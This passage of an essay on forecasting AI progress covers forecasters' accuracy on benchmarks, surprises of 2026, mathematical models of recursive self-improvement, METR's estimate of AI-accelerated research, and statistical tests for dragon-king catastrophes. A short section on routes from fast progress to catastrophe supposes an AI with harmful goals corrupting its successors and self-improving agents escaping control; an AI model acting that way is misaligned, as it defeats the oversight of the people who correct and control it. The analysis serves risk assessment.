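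The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people on their forecasts for AI in 2025. They were mostly junior, worried about AI and expecting rapid progress. Half predicted that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
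|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
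| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The participants predicted most benchmark results well. Their biggest benchmark miss was in cybersecurity. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Many of them thought companies would be reluctant to publish alarming results, so these forecasts reflected their views about corporate behavior as well as AI. Participants who expected human-level machines before 2030 and those who expected them later were about equally accurate.

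In 2026, time horizons grew faster than several forecasts had predicted. Between April 20 and May 11, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a standing panel to predict the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Even the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from a group that expects unusually fast progress, reported that AI coding had advanced faster than its forecasters expected. They cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

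In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the 2025 survey, forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* says that the long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 hours, and that she went higher in case growth had sped up. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) says the forecast was already clearly too low by early March. But in November METR published a figure of up to 27 hours for public models, which is close to her forecast. METR had introduced harder tasks in the meantime, so the two numbers may not be on the same scale.

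### The surprises of 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that an AI system must work out without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

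AI Impacts' formula can't measure this jump, because a benchmark that starts near zero has no earlier rate of progress to compare it with. A forecaster could use other benchmarks as the reference class. MATH scores went from about 7% to 50% in a year, and FrontierMath scores went from 2% to about 41%. A reader of Steinhardt's first review mentions Lambada, another language test, where scores went from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction. Benchmark designers deliberately choose tasks that current models fail, and scores can climb quickly once models start to succeed. Compared with these benchmarks, eight months was fast for ARC-AGI-3 but not extraordinary, and a score near zero at launch is weak evidence that AI is far from acquiring a skill.

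Mythos Preview is a clearer case of a jump from an existing trend. Anthropic restricted access to the model in April 2026, citing its hacking ability. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, while the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Historical jumps could also be large for some uses and not others. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was a huge advance for short messages, but it was so slow that a ship would have delivered anything over about 1,400 words sooner. A seven-month jump would be too small for AI Impacts to record, but it could be most of the time that software companies had expected to have for fixing their products before such tools arrived.

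The most famous surprises came in mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000, and people had solved only one by 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

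A little over a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) had asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve such a problem or substantially help solve one. Their median was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. But these forecasts make the results look more surprising than they were, because the question counted a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognized the solution. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication, so the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no" despite the two results of 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he gave 2% for 2027 because of this rule, but 40% for 2030.

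The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. To count, an AI system had to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal had to publish the result. Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), so that proof probably doesn't qualify. Forecasters may therefore score well on both questions as worded, even if what AI did in 2026 astonished them.

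Some people expected these results. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030. Many of the more confident ones cited a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, that his company was a year to 18 months from solving one of the problems, which the press later identified as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI solved it about 20 months after his statement. But in June 2025, the president of the Clay Institute had said that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of the problems.

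### Results below expectation

AI has also done less than people expected, sometimes in areas that matter for safety. In the first round of Steinhardt's contest, models improved more slowly than forecast at recognizing images subtly altered to fool them, even though their capabilities improved faster than forecast. A forecaster who assumed that robustness would keep pace with capability would have overestimated how reliable capable models would be.

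For the pandemic scenario, the most relevant case of AI helping less than expected is a laboratory trial. Models do well on written biology tests, which suggests they could help an untrained person do dangerous work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a team led by Shen Zhou Hong randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work either with AI models or with the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, which is not a significant difference.

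The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It can't rule out a smaller effect, because so few people in either group finished. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.6). The trial is also weak evidence about later models and about people who already have laboratory skills.

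The trial's result seems to conflict with the 2025 survey, whose participants had underestimated biological risk. But the participants had failed to predict a change in OpenAI's own rating, while the trial measured what people managed to do in the laboratory. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2, which is newer than the models in the trial, seems to have met OpenAI's standard for meaningfully helping people with basic training. Both findings could be right. A forecaster estimating the chance of an attack should give more weight to the trial, while allowing for better models since.

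### Surprises of timing and surprises of kind

In most of the misses in this record, forecasters had described the outcome but were wrong about when it would happen. Examples are a score of 50% on MATH, a gold medal at the Olympiad and an AI solution to a Millennium problem. A different kind of surprise is an outcome that nobody had considered. High-temperature superconductivity came close, because the accepted theory ruled it out. In AI, a skill that nobody thought to test for would qualify, and Ganguli and colleagues' point about open-ended inputs is a reason to expect more of these surprises.

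Forecasters had considered whether AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, but not the form the proof took. The rules they forecast under were written for a published paper that mathematicians would read and gradually accept. Alpöge instead released about 17 million lines of code for a proof checker, with no conventional paper.

Surprises of timing and surprises of kind call for different corrections to a catastrophe forecast. A forecaster who has repeatedly expected progress too late should move the predicted dates earlier and widen their range, mainly on the early side, but can keep the same list of dangers. If a company plans to have a safeguard ready by 2030 because it expects a dangerous skill in 2031, an error like the one on MATH would mean the skill arrives in 2028, two years before the safeguard. A surprise of kind shows that the list is incomplete. New dates don't fix that, so the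 forecaster has to add new routes to harm and say that others may be missing.

AI developments that forecasters foresaw but expected later are weak evidence for the black swan view, because they are closer to grey swans. They do count against forecasts that confidently extend a trend to a narrow range of years. Developments of a kind that forecasters hadn't imagined are better evidence for the black swan view, but scored forecasts can't show how common they are, because nobody writes a forecasting question about something they haven't thought of.

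### Whether surprising capabilities mean surprising disasters

The history of other technologies shows that surprising abilities and surprising disasters don't always occur together. The intercontinental missile was one of the largest jumps on AI Impacts' list, yet no country has used one in a nuclear attack. The Deepwater Horizon blowout resulted from a combination of familiar failures and required no new capability. These cases weaken the argument, sometimes made, that an AI disaster would surprise experts because AI's abilities keep surprising them.

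In the forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about existential risk. If skill at predicting AI's near future carried over to predicting disaster, the most accurate forecasters might be expected to lean toward one view of the long-run risk. The result doesn't prove that the two skills are unrelated, since nobody can yet score the long-run forecasts, but neither side of the debate over catastrophe can use the short-run record as proof that it is right.

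Faster progress can still raise the risk, and forecasters have estimated by how much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked its panel about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance of this by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the panel's first round, in 2025, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance of happening (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

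These figures allow a rough calculation of how much a capability surprise should matter. To keep it simple, suppose that progress can only be slow or rapid, and that a person starts with a 25% chance of rapid progress. Their estimate of catastrophe by 2100 is

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

If the events of 2026 raise their chance of rapid progress to 75%, the estimate becomes

0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 2% = 8%

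A drastic change of mind about the speed of AI doubles the estimated risk. That is a serious increase, but most disagreements about AI risk are much wider than a factor of two, so they must come from beliefs about something other than speed. The 2% and 10% are also judgments that have not been checked against outcomes, and a person who was badly wrong about capabilities has some reason to doubt them too.

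The same panel expected smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. It would therefore not be a black swan to them, though its date and place might surprise them.

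A surprising result matters to a particular scenario if it changes a step on the way to harm. In the invented pandemic estimate, the step that depends on AI capability is making the pathogen. Neither a proof of the Riemann hypothesis nor a high score on a written biology test shows that an attacker's chance of doing this has risen. If the novice trial were repeated with late-2026 models and most of the AI group finished the core tasks, that would be strong evidence that the chance had risen.

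## Testing whether AI progress feeds on itself

Skill at AI research is unusual among AI capabilities because it could change how fast all the others improve. Better AI systems may do better AI research, which would produce still better systems. If this feedback is strong, extending past trends will predict advances later than they actually happen, and an AI catastrophe could have the runaway mechanism that the dragon king reading requires. If it is weak, AI assistance will only make the existing trends steeper.

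### Recursive self-improvement since 1965

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

This process is now usually called recursive self-improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term for everything from AI doing a small part of the research to AI doing all of it. In this broad sense, it began years ago. Researchers used AI to find better training algorithms in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, a basic operation in neural networks, in 2022. AI systems now help write their successors' code and run experiments to improve them. The dispute is about how strong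 this feedback is.

### The growth equation

The simplest model makes the speed of progress depend on the current level of AI:

dA/dt = k·A^r

A is the level of AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, k sets the overall speed, and r measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of progress, which gives exponential growth. If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed, and growth is slower than exponential. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate keeps rising and A becomes infinite at a definite date (a finite-time singularity).

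If A starts at 1, the solution for any r other than 1 is

A(t) = [1 + (1 − r)kt]^(1/(1 − r))

With k equal to 1 a year, small differences in r produce these values:

| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.49 | 2.72 | 3.05 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | Past every bound |

After one year, the highest value is only 23% above the lowest. Errors in measuring AI are much larger, since METR's time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. It is therefore very hard to distinguish an ordinary trend from an explosion using early data. By the third year the difference is obvious, but in the explosive case only two years remain.

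Few if any researchers expect AI capability to become infinite. If a model has capability reaching infinity on some date, called the singularity, something the model leaves out must slow growth before then, such as a shortage of chips or data. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) gives the example of a 1960 model that extended the accelerating growth of the world's population and reached an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

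Smooth growth so far also does not rule out a later explosion. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) assumes that people do the engineering until AI matches them, and then AI takes over, raising r from 1 to 2. If AI doubles in power every 18 months and people start 100 times ahead, growth is an ordinary exponential for about 10 years, until AI catches up, and the singularity follows about two years later. Kendiukhov suggests that observers might see the new pattern early if AI takes over the work gradually.

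### How economists derive r

Economists build r from assumptions about how research works. They start from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1 − β)

For AI, A usually stands for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power. L is the amount of research labor and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.7, for example, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.6 times as fast. The exponent β is above zero and accounts for ideas getting harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones.

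With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, so growth is slower than exponential. The outcome can change once AI does research as well as people. The amount of AI labor is then the computing power, C, multiplied by the software's efficiency. Substituting L = C·A gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the simple growth equation with k = δ·C^λ and r = 1 + λ − β. If computing power stays fixed, growth is explosive when λ is greater than β, because the extra labor from each improvement outweighs the extra difficulty of the next one. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2, and swapping the two values gives 0.8. The difference between 32-fold and unlimited growth in the table therefore depends on two exponents that nobody can measure precisely.

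Ord points out that this is a model of a labor explosion. As A rises, the same chips can do the work of more researchers, but the researchers don't become any cleverer.

### Why the length of a cycle matters

The growth equation assumes that improvements feed back instantly. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that a singularity is impossible unless that time shrinks toward zero.

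Suppose that each cycle doubles A and takes half as long as the one before:

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + ... = 12 months

Infinitely many doublings would fit into the first year, so A would exceed any limit within that year. Suppose instead that no cycle can take less than a month, because training and testing need at least that long. The cycles then take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, followed by 1 month each. A doubles four times in the first year, a 16-fold rise, and about once a month after that. There is no singularity, but A still grows 4,096-fold in the second year.

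The cycles must also shrink fast enough for their total length to be finite. If the nth cycle took 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), cycle length would approach zero, but the total would grow without limit, so only finitely many cycles would finish by any given date. Larger improvements per cycle wouldn't help, because finitely many finite improvements have a finite sum.

Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without a singularity. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, then 30%, and the rate kept rising like this, it would outpace every exponential but remain finite at every date. Such growth is possible even with instant feedback, as in the equation dA/dt = A·log(A). In Ord's model with separate cycles, strong feedback normally produces this kind of growth and leads to a singularity only in a special case.

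Ord thinks each cycle of AI improvement very likely has a minimum length. Redesigning the software tools around an AI model can take seconds, but improving the main stage of training takes months, and developing new chip-making machines takes decades. The fastest cycles affect only a small part of AI development, so their gains would probably soon run out. Ord considers it plausible that progress would first accelerate as AI shortened the cycles, then settle into exponential growth at a much faster rate than before, and eventually level off. A safety team might find the fast stage as hard to handle as a true singularity.

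### Conditions for ruling an explosion in or out

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, offer conditions that people could check against real data. Let I be capability and I₀ its starting value. If I always improves at a speed of at least a·I^p, with a above zero and p above 1, it becomes infinite no later than

T = I₀^(1 − p) / (a(p − 1))

In the worked case, where the exponent is 1.2, this gives 1/0.2, or five years. A finite-time singularity is impossible if the speed never exceeds a·(1 + I)^p, where a is bounded and p is at most 1.

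Jafari and colleagues also derive ceilings on progress from physical limits. Electric power, cooling, memory and data connections limit how much information a data center can process each second. But these ceilings rule out a singularity only if the improvement from each unit of processing rises no faster than capability. A software-driven explosion could break that condition, because it would come from software that kept getting more out of the same chips.

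To test for an explosion, they propose measuring how the speed of improvement changes with capability. If the logarithm of speed is plotted against the logarithm of capability, the slope is p, and a slope that stays above 1 is evidence of runaway growth. The result depends on the scale used to measure capability. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard chess rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The choice of scale can also hide an explosion. If researchers tracked the logarithm of A in the worked case with r = 1.2, the slope would stay below 1 for more than three of the five years. Jafari and colleagues fix one scale, based on the logarithm of models' errors, which makes results comparable but doesn't show that the scale is the right one.

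Ord adds a more basic limitation, which is that a slope measured over a few years is evidence but can't settle whether a singularity will occur, because that depends on the whole future relationship between capability and progress. The time horizon is an especially poor measure because it would become infinite if a model completed every task of the kind METR uses with perfect reliability, even if the model still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning.

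### Estimates of the returns to research

Most published estimates give the ratio λ/β instead of r. This ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If it is above 1, λ is greater than β, so r is above 1 too.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate with earlier ones by Eth and Davidson (2025), Davidson and Houlden (2025), Erdil and colleagues (2024), and Ho and Whitfill (2025).

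| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Mainly the computing power needed to run models at a fixed test score | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | Doubling times in several fields, compared with growth in research inputs | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
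| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |

Only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies entirely above 1, and no range lies entirely below it. Chess and computer vision are also imperfect substitutes for research on today's frontier models.

Tadepalli's estimate divides the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Each year, AI models have become about 2.5 times as efficient at a fixed level of performance, while the leading laboratories' research staff has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Each doubling of research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to sustain the next round of progress.

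Tadepalli adds a condition that the simple equation leaves out. A huge number of mediocre AI researchers may never do the work of one excellent researcher, so AI must also take over the remaining human tasks fast enough that they don't hold up the rest. Tadepalli estimates how fast this happens from METR's time horizons and how long people take to complete METR's tasks. On these figures, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The resulting "capability returns", which must also exceed 1, are 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

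Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations, each of which drew its inputs from the published evidence. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% probability of an explosion, because the data are noisy and describe past rather than current AI development. The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ about tenfold, and learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

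Learning how fast the time horizon is growing would remove almost none of the uncertainty. If Tadepalli had used the 3.6-month doubling time from Kinniment and colleagues instead of about 4.3 months, the capability returns would rise to about 4.1, but efficiency would still be the limiting factor. The recent speed-up in time horizons is therefore weaker evidence of a coming explosion than it might seem.

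### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The best direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff work on it for more than 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

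The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

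METR tentatively guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. AI would then be adding about 80% to the old speed if progress is twice as fast as before, or about 32% if it is 1.4 times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

A rival explanation is reasoning models, which arrived in 2024 and work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch AI found that several measures of progress sped up around then. METR's baseline period already includes the first reasoning models, so their arrival alone can't explain the later speed-up, but further gains from the reinforcement learning used to train them could explain part of it. METR thinks factors other than AI assistance probably contributed in late 2025.

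Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. In August 2026, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under 2, though the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

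A twofold speed-up doesn't show how much of the research AI has automated. Anthropic has divided its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one, but Tadepalli notes that it published only the overall shares. People still have an advantage in judgment. Models failed to design useful tests for METR and, Newsroom America reports, did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AI improves slowly at such tasks, they could end up delaying the rest of the research.

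The speed-up also doesn't show that r is above 1. If AI assistance doubled the pace of research once and never raised it further, progress would follow a steeper curve of the same shape. An explosion would require the speed-up to keep growing as models improved, even without extra chips or staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but one measured doubling is a weak basis for an extrapolation.

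### Whether a shortage of computing power would stop it

Even with almost unlimited research labor from AI, progress could be slow if researchers had to test every idea on scarce chips. In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input, such as labor, can replace another, such as computing power. At σ = 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions, so adding researchers without adding chips produces no extra progress.

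Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate σ, which measures how easily labor can replace computing power. When their model allowed for the growing size of experiments on frontier models, σ was close to zero, which suggests that AI labor alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. Without that allowance, labor could largely replace computing power. The answer therefore depends on whether important ideas need testing at full scale or small experiments are enough.

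Tom Davidson, a co-author of two of the estimates in the table, discusses METR's results in *Updates from METR report* (2026). Growth in research labor has accelerated but growth in computing power has not, so the speed-up should have been small if there were a strict compute bottleneck. A roughly twofold speed-up therefore counts against the strictest version of the bottleneck view. But a bottleneck could still appear later, especially if many new algorithms work only on larger training runs.

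Davidson considers the results strong evidence that AI will soon be able to automate AI research fully, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, which "could go either way". Even without further acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

### Thorstad's objections and El Louadi's

Thorstad questions the claim that AI will keep improving itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, and gives several reasons to doubt it.

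One obstacle is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, drug companies produced more than 40 approved drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they produced fewer than one. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, but the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling because companies kept adding researchers and money. In an intelligence explosion, better software would supply the additional researchers. The growth equation already includes the obstacle as β, and the dispute is about whether extra AI labor can outweigh it.

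Bottlenecks could also limit how much AI speeds up research. If AI made nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would be only 10 times faster. Thorstad expects some steps, such as building factories and generating electricity, to be hard to speed up, and expects physical limits to rule out other routes to faster progress. This is a strong argument against unlimited growth, and Ord's result on generation times supports it. It is much less reassuring about catastrophe, because research at 10 times the old speed would produce a decade of progress every year.

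Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains. This argument is weakened by its dependence on the choice of scale. For example, when a chess program's Elo rating rises linearly, its expected odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Still, Thorstad can fairly ask people who predict an intelligence explosion to say which scale they mean.

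Defenders of the idea sometimes generalize from a single moment in history. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, but that this small advantage made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that one favorable case, from a time when many easy discoveries remained, can't show that small gains in ability will keep producing such large returns. METR's finding covers about a year at one company, so it calls for the same caution.

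In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, dated November 30, 2025, El Louadi argued that nobody had ever seen sustained, autonomous self-improvement. Experiments had produced modest gains that leveled off after one or two cycles, and human researchers had originated every major advance in AI design since 2023. El Louadi also pointed to rising costs. Yearly research spending grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on the MMLU exams fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The exam comparison is weak evidence because scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

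El Louadi found no sign of accelerating progress, but a year later METR measured an acceleration at Anthropic and attributed most of it to AI. METR's finding is weaker evidence against El Louadi's claim about autonomous self-improvement, because the researchers METR studied worked with AI and still supplied much of the judgment themselves.

### From fast progress to catastrophe

Fast progress does not kill anyone by itself. Ord describes several ways in which it could make a catastrophe more likely:

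- AI capabilities could advance faster than safety research, company decisions and society's response.
- A single AI system with harmful goals could corrupt all the systems that came after it.
- Larger jumps between models could leave no time to learn from the mistakes of moderately capable ones.
- A lead of a few months could become large enough for one developer to dominate the rest.

The first of these dangers depends on how fast AI capabilities advance compared with safety research and governance. Suppose a safety team needs 12 months to develop a reliable test for a new kind of model. If AI speeds up capability research tenfold and safety research not at all, capabilities advance by 10 years' worth of ordinary progress before the test is ready. If both speed up tenfold, the test takes 1.2 months and capabilities advance by one year's worth. But legislation and public debate are harder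 to speed up because they depend on people. Ord suggests that these dangers may justify limits on self-improvement, including speed limits or bans on some approaches.

Harm still depends on the other conditions, such as misuse or misaligned behavior and the failure of safeguards. Some feedback can exist while the danger remains small, as with Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this danger.

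### Whether the result would be a dragon king

Strong recursive self-improvement would be the separate amplifying mechanism that Sornette and Ouillon's definition of a dragon king requires, because ordinary AI incidents don't depend on AI systems building better AI systems.

The mechanism amplifies AI capability, though, whereas a dragon king is an extreme event. A catastrophe would therefore count as a dragon king only if the feedback made the harm much larger. That could happen if self-improvement quickly produced agents that far outmatched everyone else's defenses, and those agents then escaped control. An AI-assisted pandemic would not count if the attackers used an older model whose skills came from ordinary training, even if AI research was speeding up at the time. Feedback elsewhere, such as in the human institutions that *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* examines, would need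 its own test.

A dragon king doesn't require a mathematical singularity. Kendiukhov quotes Johansen and Sornette (2001), who regard singularities as idealizations that never occur in nature but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". A shift from human-speed to machine-speed research could be such a change even if cycles never became shorter than a month.

The evidence so far shows that AI progress feeds on itself, but not how strongly. If AI continues to only roughly double the speed of research, the trend reading fits better, though the trend would be steeper. The dragon king reading would become more convincing if the speed-up rose from twofold to threefold and then fivefold while growth in chips and staff stayed steady, and if the time between generations of models kept falling. Developers already hold most of the data needed to check this, but outsiders can see only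 what the companies choose to release.

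## Looking for warning signs of a tipping point

If an AI catastrophe would be a dragon king, the process behind it should leave traces as it builds up. Researchers who study dragon kings test for events too large to fit the usual pattern, measure how slowly a system recovers from shocks, and fit curves to estimate a critical date. Sornette holds that no single method can diagnose a dragon king and that researchers need "a battery of tools". Each tool needs a particular kind of data, and little of it exists for AI so far.

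### Outlier tests

An outlier test checks whether the largest events fit the distribution that the other events follow. Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, propose a simple one:

1. For each size, calculate the share of events that exceed it.
2. Fit a power law to the large events, for example those between the top 10% and the top 1%. Leave out the very largest so that they don't distort the fit.
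3. If the fitted share is q and there are n events, calculate the range that chance would produce 95% of the time, which is q ± 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n).
4. Treat events outside the range as likely dragon kings.

With 1,000 events and a fitted share of 1%, the range is about 0.4% to 1.6%. Between 4 and 16 events of that size would be compatible with the power law, while 25 would suggest that something else was producing them.

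Whether an event looks like a dragon king can depend on which events the researcher uses to fit the curve. Janczura and Weron examined US catastrophe losses from 1990 to 2004, the largest of which came from Hurricane Andrew, the Northridge earthquake and the attacks of September 11. None was an outlier from a power law fitted to the large losses, but two of the three seemed to be outliers from a curve fitted to all the losses. They found the same pattern in 1,543 falls in the Nasdaq stock index, and conclude that dragon kings are "a model dependent feature". Sornette and Ouillon reply that if large falls need a different curve from small ones, a different mechanism is probably at work. Curve fitting alone can't settle this, so calling an event a dragon king requires separate evidence of the mechanism.

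A single huge event is especially hard to judge. Under a power law, the chance that the largest event is at least ten times the second largest is 10^(−α), where α is the exponent. For the catastrophe losses, α was 0.97, so a gap that wide would appear by chance about 11% of the time. *Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions* (2011) presents two tests that can detect even one dragon king in a small sample. One compares the average size of the suspected dragon kings with that of the rest. According to Sornette and Ouillon, the tests identified London and Moscow as dragon kings among their countries' cities but found none in Germany.

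Nobody can run these tests on AI catastrophes because none has happened. Researchers could test the losses from ordinary AI incidents, but that would show only whether some of those incidents were unusual. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) treats convincing statistical evidence of a dragon king as a prerequisite for studying its mechanism and trying to forecast it. By that standard, it is premature to call AI catastrophe a dragon king.

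### What survives without the test

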